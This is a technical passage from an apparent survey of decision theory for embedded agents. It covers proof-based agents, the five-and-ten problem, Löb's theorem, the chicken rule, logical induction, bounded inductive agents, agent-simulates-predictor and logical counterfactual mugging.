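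CDT refuses to pay, since paying doesn't affect the scandal. But it defects against an identical program in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it considers outcomes in which the two programs act differently, which is impossible. A causalist who thinks defecting is rational will reject this half of the argument.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which a CDT agent that can rewrite its own code would not repair itself. A second blackmailer has already copied the agent's original code and can release a virus that costs both of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The blackmailer will release the virus only if the copied code shows that the agent would pay. The agent may rewrite itself before the blackmailer decides, but rewriting has no causal effect on the copy. If the agent expects the copy to show that it would pay, becoming an agent that refuses only raises its loss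 from $100 million to $150 million, so it would spend up to $49 million to avoid the change.

### Setting the output in a graph

Soares and Fallenstein's first construction adapts the causal intervention, which *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes as replacing one variable's equation with a constant. As in FDT, the variable is the output of A(). In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, setting this variable sets both players' actions, so the agent expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates.

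Soares and Fallenstein can't say in general which other nodes depend on the node for A()'s output. The opponent's program might be written in another language or disguised, and a description of the world in terms of molecules doesn't list any programs. Even a reliable way to find exact copies wouldn't be enough. Suppose the opponent does what A() does with probability 0.8 and the opposite otherwise. The graph then needs a second arrow into the opponent's action, from a source of randomness. With both arrows, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Without the arrow from A() to the opponent, defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating.

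Programs that resemble A() without containing it are harder still to handle. An opponent might act on a rough model of the agent, and we would need to know whether that model would also predict cooperation if A() cooperated. This requires a rule for how changing one logical fact affects another, which Soares and Fallenstein don't have.

Work on learning agents has recently run into the same difficulty. Game theorists usually assume that when one player considers a different action, the other players' policies stay the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) drops that assumption, because the policies of similar agents may be functionally related, and models the possible relations. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium in a Prisoner's Dilemma that is played only once. But the definition of this equilibrium assumes that everyone already accepts the same method of evaluating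 counterfactual behaviour, so theorists can't use it to determine which method is right.

### Searching for proofs

The second construction does without a graph. The code of E() already determines how the outcome depends on A(), so the agent can look for proofs about it. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to state and prove facts about programs. The procedure lists the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o in turn, it goes through the actions and asks whether PA proves

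A() = a → E() = o.

It returns the first action for which the answer is yes. If there is none, it returns the alphabetically first action.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, the outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The procedure first looks for a proof that cooperating yields 3, then for a proof that defecting yields 3. It finds neither, because the opponent always makes the same move as the agent. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates. It doesn't need to locate the opponent's copy of A(), because a proof about E() covers every place where E() runs A(). Against the blackmailer with the copied code, it also proves that refusing leads to no blackmail, and refuses.

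The procedure needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a search for a proof would ever succeed. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice and don't expect anyone to run the procedure. More seriously, the procedure works only if the relevant proofs exist, and they may not if outcomes depend on chance or if other agents are searching for proofs about this agent.

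Being able to prove things about others can also be a handicap. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent simulates the human and writes 1.

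The if-then statements in these proofs cause another problem, because in logic "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. Suppose a program always outputs Low, and the payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. PA proves that the program doesn't output Medium, so PA also proves "if the program outputs Medium, the payoff is 3". If the procedure considers Medium before High, it names Medium as the program's best action. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program "chose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is also an agent.

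### The five-and-ten problem

The same feature of the arrow can mislead an agent about itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The universe is a program U() that returns 10 if A() = 10 and 5 if A() = 5. The agent knows both programs. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

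(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y),

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5. Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0, which states that taking $5 yields 5 and taking $10 yields nothing.

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
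3. So A() = 5 and U() = 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. A() = 10 is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore P is true.

These steps show only that P is true if it is provable. But they just follow the code of the two programs, which PA can also do, so PA proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem (1955), PA then also proves P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

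Every step is valid, and P is true. PA also proves that taking $10 yields 10, since this follows from the code of U() alone. The two conditionals about taking $10 together imply that the agent doesn't take it, which is also true. The agent goes wrong by treating a provable conditional as a fact about what taking $10 would lead to. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious, and thinking longer won't help the agent avoid this mistake.

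Löb's theorem is surprising because it shows that PA proves P whenever it proves "if P is provable, then P". □P means "PA proves P". The argument starts from a sentence S constructed to be equivalent to "□S → P", or "if this sentence is provable, then P".

1. If S is provable, then PA proves □S → P. It also proves □S, because it can check the proof of S. So it proves P.
2. PA can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves □S → □P.
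3. By assumption, PA proves □P → P. With step 2, this gives □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so PA has now proved S. It can check that proof, so it proves □S, and by step 3 it proves P.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to self-referring sentences and three assumptions about proof or belief, which steps 1 and 2 use. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief make the same assumptions. One of these logics also requires that an agent never believe a contradiction, which we can write as "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true". If that logic allows self-referring sentences, it proves a contradiction by Löb's theorem. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this.

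Spurious proofs can also mislead a more symmetric agent. Demski and Garrabrant admit that theirs is lopsided, because it takes $5 when it finds a certain kind of proof and $10 by default. Suppose the agent instead looks at short proofs first and acts on the first one it finds about both actions. It then takes the $10, because the natural proof is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how to make it take the $5, by adding a long calculation that the universe runs before paying out the $10. The natural proof has to work through that calculation, while the spurious one can ignore it and stays about as long as before. If the calculation ended in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action.

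The problem can also arise for agents with limited computing power. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for such agents. Uncertainty doesn't remove the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%.

### The chicken rule

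*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that the mistake can depend on the order in which an agent looks for proofs. The agent in this model has a halting oracle and a list of possible payoffs for each action. It goes down each list, records the first payoff that PA proves, and takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

Suppose the agent first checks whether PA proves that taking the $5 leads to 5 and that taking the $10 leads to 0. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, PA would also prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0". The agent would then record 0 for the $10 and take the $5. So if PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, the agent won't take it. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent won't take the $10.

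Now suppose the agent starts by checking whether $10 leads to 10. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would record 10 for it and take it, and PA would have proved something false. As long as PA proves only truths, there is no such proof, and the agent takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen shows that starting every list with the best conceivable payoff is the only order that guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure also starts with the best outcome, which is why it works when it evaluates itself, although it can fail when it evaluates the program that always outputs Low.

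Vladimir Nesov's chicken rule has the same effect. Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action. If so, it immediately takes that action. If PA proves only truths, the agent never has to do this, because taking the action would make the proof's conclusion false. So PA can't rule out any of the agent's actions.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) applies the rule to Newcomb's problem. The agent first checks the chicken rule, then finds a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff. The environment fills the opaque box by running the agent's own program, so PA can prove from the environment's code that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. PA can't also prove that taking one box yields $42, because it would then follow that the agent doesn't take one box, and the chicken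 rule would make the agent take one box, contradicting the proof. The agent therefore takes one box.

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent deliberately undermines its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. In a setting with probabilities, the natural analogue is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal. The rule also relies on the agent finding every consequence of what it has proved. An agent with an incomplete search might use the fact that it won't take the $10 to prove that taking it leads to nothing, without ever listing that fact as a theorem, in which case the rule would never apply.

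Even when the rule works as intended, the remaining conditionals can be strange. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Suppose an agent takes action 1 if PA proves that the agent won't (the chicken rule) or if PA proves that action 1 yields 10. Otherwise it takes action 2. The following argument then works in PA.

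1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then it has found one of the two proofs, and PA can check this, so PA proves that the agent takes action 1.
2. If the agent found a proof that it won't take action 1, PA has proved a contradiction.
3. If it found a proof that action 1 pays 10, PA has proved that it will receive 10, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.
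4. Either way PA is inconsistent, so action 1 pays 0.

So PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0, and the agent takes 5 instead. But the agent can't affect whether arithmetic is consistent, and if it is, action 1 pays 10. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* concludes that we should trust our intuition that the payoff of 0 isn't a real consequence of the action.

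Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a similar case, in which a troll blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it as a result of an inconsistency in the agent's logic. A proof-based agent proves that crossing would end in an explosion, so it doesn't cross. Demski suggests that, on one interpretation, this makes proof-based decision theory essentially a version of EDT. The agent doesn't cross because crossing would be evidence that its logic is inconsistent, just as a smoker who follows EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence of a lesion. If that is right, searching for proofs doesn't distinguish what an action leads to from what it is evidence of, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted a replacement for EDT to make that distinction.

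### Forgetting one's own output

Leong, in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, proposes that the agent replace an impossible supposition with a consistent one by erasing some of what it knows about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets everything except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0, so it takes the $10. If it had remembered that it maximises utility, only one choice would have been consistent with its knowledge, leaving it nothing to decide. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten its output.

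Leong finds a program that is similar to the agent's but does give the other output, and puts it everywhere that the agent's program matters, rather than asking what would happen if the agent's own program gave a different output. Benson-Tilsen considers a related idea, asking how much money any program that takes the $10 would get. That gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem, but Benson-Tilsen prefers to study what follows from the agent's own output, because the aim is to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

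Erasing too much can also cause trouble. Suppose that an agent in transparent Newcomb gets a second choice afterwards, between $1,000 and $2,000 if it took one box, or between nothing and $10 million if it took both. If it forgets that it maximises utility, it can't tell what taking both boxes is worth, because it no longer knows what it would choose next. Leong has the agent choose a single policy for all the decisions together. The best policy is then to take both boxes and afterwards the $10 million.

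Demski objects that the proposal hardly reduces the problem, because it leaves so much open about what to forget. He also thinks an agent has to judge its actions from inside a universe that is already fully specified, including the agent's own code. Leong replies that the idea is at an early stage, and that a consistent supposition is easier to justify than an inconsistent one. When Leong asks which impossible actions an agent should consider, Demski answers that a decision procedure already comes with a set of outputs to evaluate, and that the difficulty is working out their consequences.

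Leong's proposal works well in the five-and-ten problem because the payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes, so any program that takes the $10 will do. It is less helpful when an opponent acts on a rough model of the agent. Demski's objection seems right here, because we would have to decide whether the rough model changes when we replace the agent's program, and the graphical construction already left that question open.

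A participant in a related discussion doubts that logic is the right setting for these suppositions, because the answer can depend on the order of inference. If 1 + 1 = 3, then 2 = 3, since 2 = 1 + 1. But we can also write each 1 as 1 + 1 − 1, which becomes 3 − 1, so 2 = 1 + 1 = (3 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 4. Benson-Tilsen's agent has a similar problem when it can prove that it won't take the $10, because it then records whichever payoff it tries first.

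The chicken rule partly answers this objection. It prevents PA from refuting the supposition that the agent takes the $10, so PA can't derive two different payoffs from that supposition. We have no similar protection when we suppose that 1 + 1 = 3, or that some other program gives an output we know it doesn't give. The example about the consistency of PA also shows that an agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from a supposition that PA can't refute.

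### Why study such simple agents?

Demski and Garrabrant study the five-and-ten problem because it shows that we don't understand how to evaluate actions even when everything about the world is known, not because they worry that future machines will be paralysed by knowing their own actions. Nobody expects a real agent to choose between two bills by searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic. Demski and Garrabrant compare the objection that this is unrealistic to a programmer's complaint that a theorist's abstract model would take far too long to run. The theorist replies that the model is meant to help us understand something that also matters for programs we can run.

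People easily reason about actions they know they won't take. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. This prediction is odd but harmless, because she still takes the $10. A formal agent can make an equally absurd prediction about taking the $10 and have no way to discover its mistake.

Simple models also make it possible to prove theorems. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each of two programs cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other does. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so both cooperate. The programs don't need identical code, and neither will cooperate with a program that always defects. Critch extends such results to programs with limited resources,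 and *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) uses Critch's version of Löb's theorem to prove further theorems.

The same theorem therefore leads one agent to take the $5 and two others to cooperate. A weaker logic that blocked the spurious proof would probably also block this proof of cooperation. One researcher who helped develop proof-based agents accepts that these models have a more basic limitation. They require a world the agent can describe with formulas about provability, but ours looks more like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly update by simple local rules. An agent in such a world may have to act long before it can prove the consequences of any of its actions.

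## How should a theory treat unproved mathematical facts?

An agent that must act before it can finish a proof needs probabilities for mathematical statements, but ordinary probability theory requires a probability of 0 or 1 for any statement that arithmetic can prove or disprove. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why, using the claim φ that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, arithmetic proves it, so "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ" is also a theorem. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an agent certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ. If φ is false, the same argument makes the agent certain of "not φ".

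Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would naturally give φ a probability of about 0.1. She can improve this estimate just by thinking, which she couldn't do when guessing how a hidden coin has landed. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that we shouldn't expect the estimates of an agent with limited computing power to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation.

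Logical omniscience also makes the theory's advice useless in some simple choices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of an agent choosing between 0.6 for certain and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit and take that option if it is 1, but nobody can do the calculation. If nothing the agent can compute predicts the digit better than chance, the agent should value the digit at 0.5 and take the 0.6.

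### Early attempts to drop the assumption

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that a person's probabilities need to respect an implication only once she has established it. So she may give φ a probability below 1 until she has done the calculation. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this doesn't determine what the probability should be in the meantime, so it could be 0.1 or 0.9.

Daniel Garber's proposal of 1983 came from a puzzle about evidence. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it. Call the theory T and the anomaly E. Physicists were already certain of E, so conditioning on it couldn't make T more probable, yet Einstein's result seemed to support the theory. Garber's answer is that physicists learned a logical fact L, that T implies E. He lets the probability function treat L as a basic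 sentence with no inner structure, so that L can have a probability between 0 and 1. He also requires

P(T and L and E) = P(T and L),

so that anyone who accepts T and L accepts E as well.

Suppose a physicist gives T a probability of 0.3, and gives L a probability of 0.8 if T is true and 0.4 if it is false. On learning L, she raises her probability for T to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.28), or about 0.46. Garber's condition allows this increase but doesn't require it, because it doesn't fix the values 0.8 and 0.4. His agent is also omniscient about the logic of "and", "or" and "not". That is too much for a real agent, because the truth table of a formula with 300 basic sentences has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows.

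Lipman's *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999) starts from choices instead of probabilities. Suppose a person can take either $100 or a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and holds $200 otherwise. If the digit isn't 1, Savage's framework treats taking the box as the same act as taking $200 in cash, because both pay $200 in every consistent state. To represent the person's doubt about the digit, the theorist needs an impossible world in which it is 1.

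Lipman gives three reasons not to add all the impossible worlds to Savage's states. First, a person who can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits would need at least 100,000 states where one was enough before, and she would have to rank all the acts defined on them. Second, some of the new states would be very strange, such as one in which 200 times 1 isn't 200. Third, Savage's theory requires sensible preferences conditional on any event, but it is hard to see which envelope she should want if she learns that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A.

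Lipman therefore keeps the ordinary states and acts, and infers from the person's preferences which impossible worlds to add. He takes as given what she would prefer after receiving each consistent set of information. Two sets of information are logically equivalent if they are true in the same possible states. If she would choose differently after receiving one than after the other, she hasn't recognised the equivalence, and Lipman adds an impossible world where only one of them is true. He counts information I as at least as informative to her as J if I implies J and adding J to I wouldn't change her preferences.

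He proves that, given one further mild assumption, her preferences maximise expected utility over the enlarged set of worlds if they meet two conditions. First, for any information she receives, some utility function must represent her resulting preferences. Second, the "at least as informative" relation must be transitive, and a set of statements I must be at least as informative as a set J whenever I is at least as informative as each statement in J separately.

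Transitivity is a restrictive condition. Suppose the person has time for only one step of reasoning, which can take her from I to J or from J to K. Then I is as informative to her as J, and J is as informative as K, but I isn't as informative as K. Lipman acknowledges that his theory excludes reasoners with a fixed amount of time, and these are the agents that most need such a theory.

The theory also represents choices but provides no guidance on making them. If the person cares only about the expected amount of money and prefers the $100, the theory represents her as giving the impossible world a probability above 0.5. If she thinks the ten digits are equally likely, the box is worth $180 to her and she takes it. Lipman's conditions permit both choices, although only the second seems sensible for someone who can't do the calculation.

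### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues try to say what makes probabilities for unproved mathematical sentences reasonable and how they should improve as an agent thinks longer. They imagine a reasoner who each day sets a price for a share in every sentence of a formal language. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.30 represents a probability of 0.3. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems, for example by searching through longer and longer proofs.

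Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. A trader is a program that sees the prices so far and places orders, and it must compute its order for day n in time polynomial in n. To value a trader's holdings when some sentences are not yet proved or disproved, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of "true" and "false" that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. I will call these assignments plausible worlds. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, is bounded below but not above. The market is a **logical inductor** if no trader exploits it.

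For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50, and the deductive process publishes this theorem on day 100. A trader buys one share a day. By day 99 it has spent $49.50, which it would lose in a plausible world where the sentence is false. From day 100 the sentence is true in every plausible world, so each share is worth $1 and the trader's net worth rises by 50 cents a day without end. The reasoner must therefore eventually abandon that price.

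A share can also gain value when nobody ever proves or disproves its sentence. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares in φ at 20 cents and 10 in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. If the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither φ nor ψ has a proof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a market that pays only when someone proves a sentence, where prices would measure provability. If neither a sentence nor its negation had a proof, both prices could fall to zero, but the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1.

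Sentences about the market itself require one more restriction on traders' orders. If a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would balance the trader's orders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm uses this property to build an inductor. Each day it combines more traders into a single large one and looks for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain.

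"Logical Induction" proves each property of inductors by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price settles. If the price of a sentence that nobody can refute fell to zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, one at 25, one at 12.5 and so on. It would spend at most $1 on an ever-growing number of shares that might each be worth $1. An inductor therefore never becomes certain that a sentence is false unless the axioms refute it.

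The same method shows that inductors learn patterns. If no efficient program can predict the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, because traders would profit from any lasting departure from that price. If an efficient program can write out a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if the deductive process takes far longer to prove it. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, with every sentence the axioms prove priced at $1 and every sentence they refute priced at $0.

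None of this restricts the prices on any particular day. If we replaced an inductor's prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, it would still be an inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their algorithm wastes resources and converges slowly, and that it isn't a method for making decisions. *ARCHES* adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner would need for a given task. So the criterion answers Hacking's open question for a long series of digits, but an agent can't use it to decide what odds to accept on one digit today.

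### Learning what an act would lead to

An agent can still use an inductor's prices as EDT uses probabilities. To value taking the $10, it divides the price of "I take the $10 and receive $10" by the price of "I take the $10", does the same for the other possible payoffs, and averages the payoffs using these ratios as weights. But if it starts out valuing taking the $10 less than taking the $5, it takes the $5 every day. Both prices in each ratio then fall towards zero, and traders have almost nothing to gain by correcting the ratio, because bets on what follows from taking the $10 never pay. Benson-Tilsen's *Desiderata for decision theory* describes an agent that thinks taking the $10 will lead to bees, so it never takes the $10 and never finds out that it is wrong.

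The agent can escape by exploring. If it chooses at random on 1% of days, it takes the $10 repeatedly, so traders can profit from a wrong ratio. But it may also do something disastrous, like taking the hiker's path over the cliff, and Benson-Tilsen notes that avoiding such acts seems to conflict directly with the need to explore.

Exploration also misleads the agent when a predictor can't tell which days the agent will explore. One response is early exploration, in which an early stage of the inductor that uses little compute determines whether the agent explores, so that a weaker predictor can work out the decision. But the later stages also have access to that decision. On an ordinary day they rule out exploration, so some acts have probability zero again.

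Nisan Stiennon's *An environment for studying counterfactuals* reproduces this difficulty in a small model. The agent receives a prior P and an observation O and, for each act, returns a probability distribution over what would happen. The environment uses these distributions to calculate each act's expected utility. It usually performs the act with the highest expected utility on the agent's behalf, but on a small fraction of runs it performs an exploratory act instead. The observation can reveal whether the run is exploratory.

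P must correctly describe the agent's behaviour, which itself depends on P. Stiennon uses a fixed-point theorem to get a P that leads to the behaviour it describes. An agent does well if it gets high utility and its distribution for the act it actually performs is accurate.

Suppose a light is green or red with equal probability. Going left yields 10 if the light is green and 0 if it is red, and going right always yields 6. An agent that ignores O and conditions only on its acts values left at 5 and right at 6, so it goes right and gets 6. If it used the light, it could average 8, ignoring the effects of exploration. But suppose O reveals both that the light is green and that the agent isn't exploring. If the agent always goes right then, left has probability zero and no defined value. The agent can assign left any value below 6, and its distribution for right will still be accurate.

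In this example the agent could condition on the light and ignore what it knows about exploration, because the observation divides neatly into two parts. But updating on O represents an inductor's progress as it thinks longer, and longer thought may reveal facts about payoffs and exploration together. Stiennon regards exploration as a hack in a single decision, where its only benefit is to make the probabilities defined. Stiennon thinks a better theory would use the uncertainty an agent already has about its choice because it hasn't finished thinking.

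### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the question of what reward untaken options would have given. They illustrate the problem with a choice between options a and b. Option a gives a reward of 0.5. Option b gives 1 if the agent's program chooses a in this very problem, and 0 otherwise. If a logically omniscient agent is certain it will choose a, it knows that b gives 1, so it chooses b. If it is certain it will choose b, it knows that b gives 0, so it chooses a. So a logically omniscient agent cannot always choose the better option in this problem.

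Their theory concerns agents that face a long series of decision problems. In each round t, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward as e, and receives a reward r, where e and r are both between 0 and 1. The theorist also fixes a class of hypotheses, which are programs that output a recommended option and a promised reward in each round. A **boundedly rational inductive agent** satisfies two conditions.

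- *No overestimation.* The average of e − r over the first T rounds has a limit of at most 0 as T grows.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. Over those tests, the total of reward minus promise must fall without limit.

The agent can thus keep rejecting a generous promise only if it has repeatedly found that such promises fail.

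One hypothesis always recommends a and promises 0.5. Option a pays exactly 0.5, so the hypothesis's total never falls, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.5 in nearly every round. Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 0.5 in the limit. Option b pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take a in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

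The same reasoning works for bets on π. Suppose the agent can take either the value of a late binary digit or a sure amount x, which varies between rounds. One hypothesis promises x for the sure amount, and the agent always receives x when it takes that option. Another promises slightly less than 0.5 for the digit, and the digit pays more than that on average if the agent's choice of when to test the hypothesis is unrelated to the digits. The agent must then earn at least the larger of x and 0.5 on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by learning to take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure amount when x is above 0.5, as when x is 0.6.

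Oesterheld and colleagues construct such agents with an auction. In every round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance whose total grows without limit, so one that has lost its wealth will eventually get another chance. The agent must have more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, but only slightly more.

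Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that such an agent learns to get at least as much as any payoff that an efficient program can identify and guarantee. It therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and they say it generally agrees with EDT in such problems. A usual standard in learning theory compares an agent's rewards with what other options would have paid. Always choosing a over b looks like a failure by that standard, because b would have paid 1 in every round and the agent's regret grows by 0.5 each time. Oesterheld and colleagues reject the standard because an agent that switched to b would not get the extra 0.5.

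The results are weaker when two of these agents play each other. The pair can learn almost any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so the agents can learn to cooperate and get 2 each. They can also learn to defect nearly always and average just above 1 each. The conditions therefore allow agents that care only about the current round to cooperate, but don't guarantee that they will.

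### When the agent can compute the forecast

A more capable agent can do worse in Newcomb's problem. In the version called "agent simulates predictor", the predictor knows the agent's program but has much less computing power. The agent knows the predictor's program and has time to run it.

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns the forecast.
2. Whatever the forecast is, taking both boxes now pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
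3. The predictor can't repeat the agent's whole calculation, but it can work out from the agent's program that steps 1 and 2 will end in two-boxing. It leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The agent gets $1,000.

An agent would get $1,000,000 if it took one box without computing the forecast and its program was simple enough for the predictor to see this. The problem resembles transparent Newcomb, except that the agent can calculate the forecast instead of looking into the box. UDT avoids the loss in transparent Newcomb by choosing a policy before considering its observations, but it still loses here if it first considers everything it has calculated. Benson-Tilsen wants a decision theory to recommend taking one box in this problem, and considers it unclear how UDT could set aside logical facts as it sets aside observations.

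If the predictor can't foresee when an agent that learns from an inductor will explore, exploring leads the agent to prefer both boxes, as with the earlier predictor that missed random departures from a plan. Testing hypotheses' promises helps only if the predictor can foresee the tests. Otherwise, the hypothesis that promises $1,000,000 for taking one box will fail them.

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies learning agents, doubts that the problem is fair. In a discussion of Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she recalls a joke about a "predictor" whose only line of code is "return DEFECT", with a comment claiming that it defects only because it knows you will. Your choice doesn't affect this program, so you should defect. Kosoy thinks a sufficiently weak predictor is no different, and that an agent shouldn't give up $1,000 because someone calls a fixed output a prediction.

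Demski agrees that some predictors are too weak for the agent to care about. But a slow predictor may still be able to follow the agent's early thinking. If the agent decides early to take one box, the predictor can see that and fill the opaque box. Demski suggests that the agent could spend part of its time practising on smaller problems of the same kind, where it might learn that it does better when it is predictable. He concedes that if it learns this too late, it should probably take both boxes.

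Kosoy also questions whether the description is consistent. An agent much more powerful than the predictor could run the predictor and then do the opposite of the forecast, so we can't just assume that the forecast will be right. Demski replies that the agent could do this but has no reason to.

Later in the exchange, Kosoy proposes a version that a learning agent can handle. The predictor simulates the agent successfully unless the agent runs a program too expensive for the predictor to follow, in which case the forecast may be wrong and might default to two-boxing. Over many rounds, the agent can learn that the opaque box is full if it avoids expensive programs and takes one box. If it can't exploit the predictor, it converges to one-boxing. Computing the forecast is then something the agent does, with consequences of its own, and the agent can decide that it isn't worth doing. (Kosoy's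 wider objection is to separating choice from learning at all.)

Whether "agent simulates predictor" is fair depends on what would change the forecast. The predictor "return DEFECT" makes the same forecast for every program, so even FDT and UDT recommend taking both boxes against it. A predictor that examines programs would fill the box for an agent whose code plainly takes one box, but it might not recognise a long, obscure program that does the same. The two programs would then get different payoffs, so this version fails the earlier test that agents with the same policy have the same chance of each payoff. It is a problem about programs in Wyeth's sense. One requirement on Benson-Tilsen's list is that an agent should do as well as others on problems that are fair except for penalising the use of time or memory. Someone who accepts that requirement can count "agent simulates predictor"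 as a reasonable test and still exclude "return DEFECT".

### A coin made of mathematics

Counterfactual mugging raises a similar question if the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is odd (heads) and may pay $10,000 if it is even (tails). Suppose the digit is odd and the agent has just calculated it.

Let t be the agent's prior probability of an even digit. UDT recommends paying if t is above about 0.0099, by the same calculation as for the coin. With a coin, the natural prior is the one the agent had before the toss. But the digit always had its value, so the theorist has to decide how much calculation the prior should take into account.

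| What the prior contains | Probability of an even digit | Value of a policy of paying | UDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calculation of the digit | 0.5 | $4,950 | Pay |
| "Odd" from a program that is right 95% of the time | 0.05 | $405 | Pay |
| "Odd" from a program that is right 99.5% of the time | 0.005 | −$49.50 | Refuse |
| A proof that the digit is odd | 0 | −$100 | Refuse |

A prior without logical omniscience is therefore necessary but not sufficient for paying. The agent in the third row is still uncertain about the digit, yet it refuses to pay.

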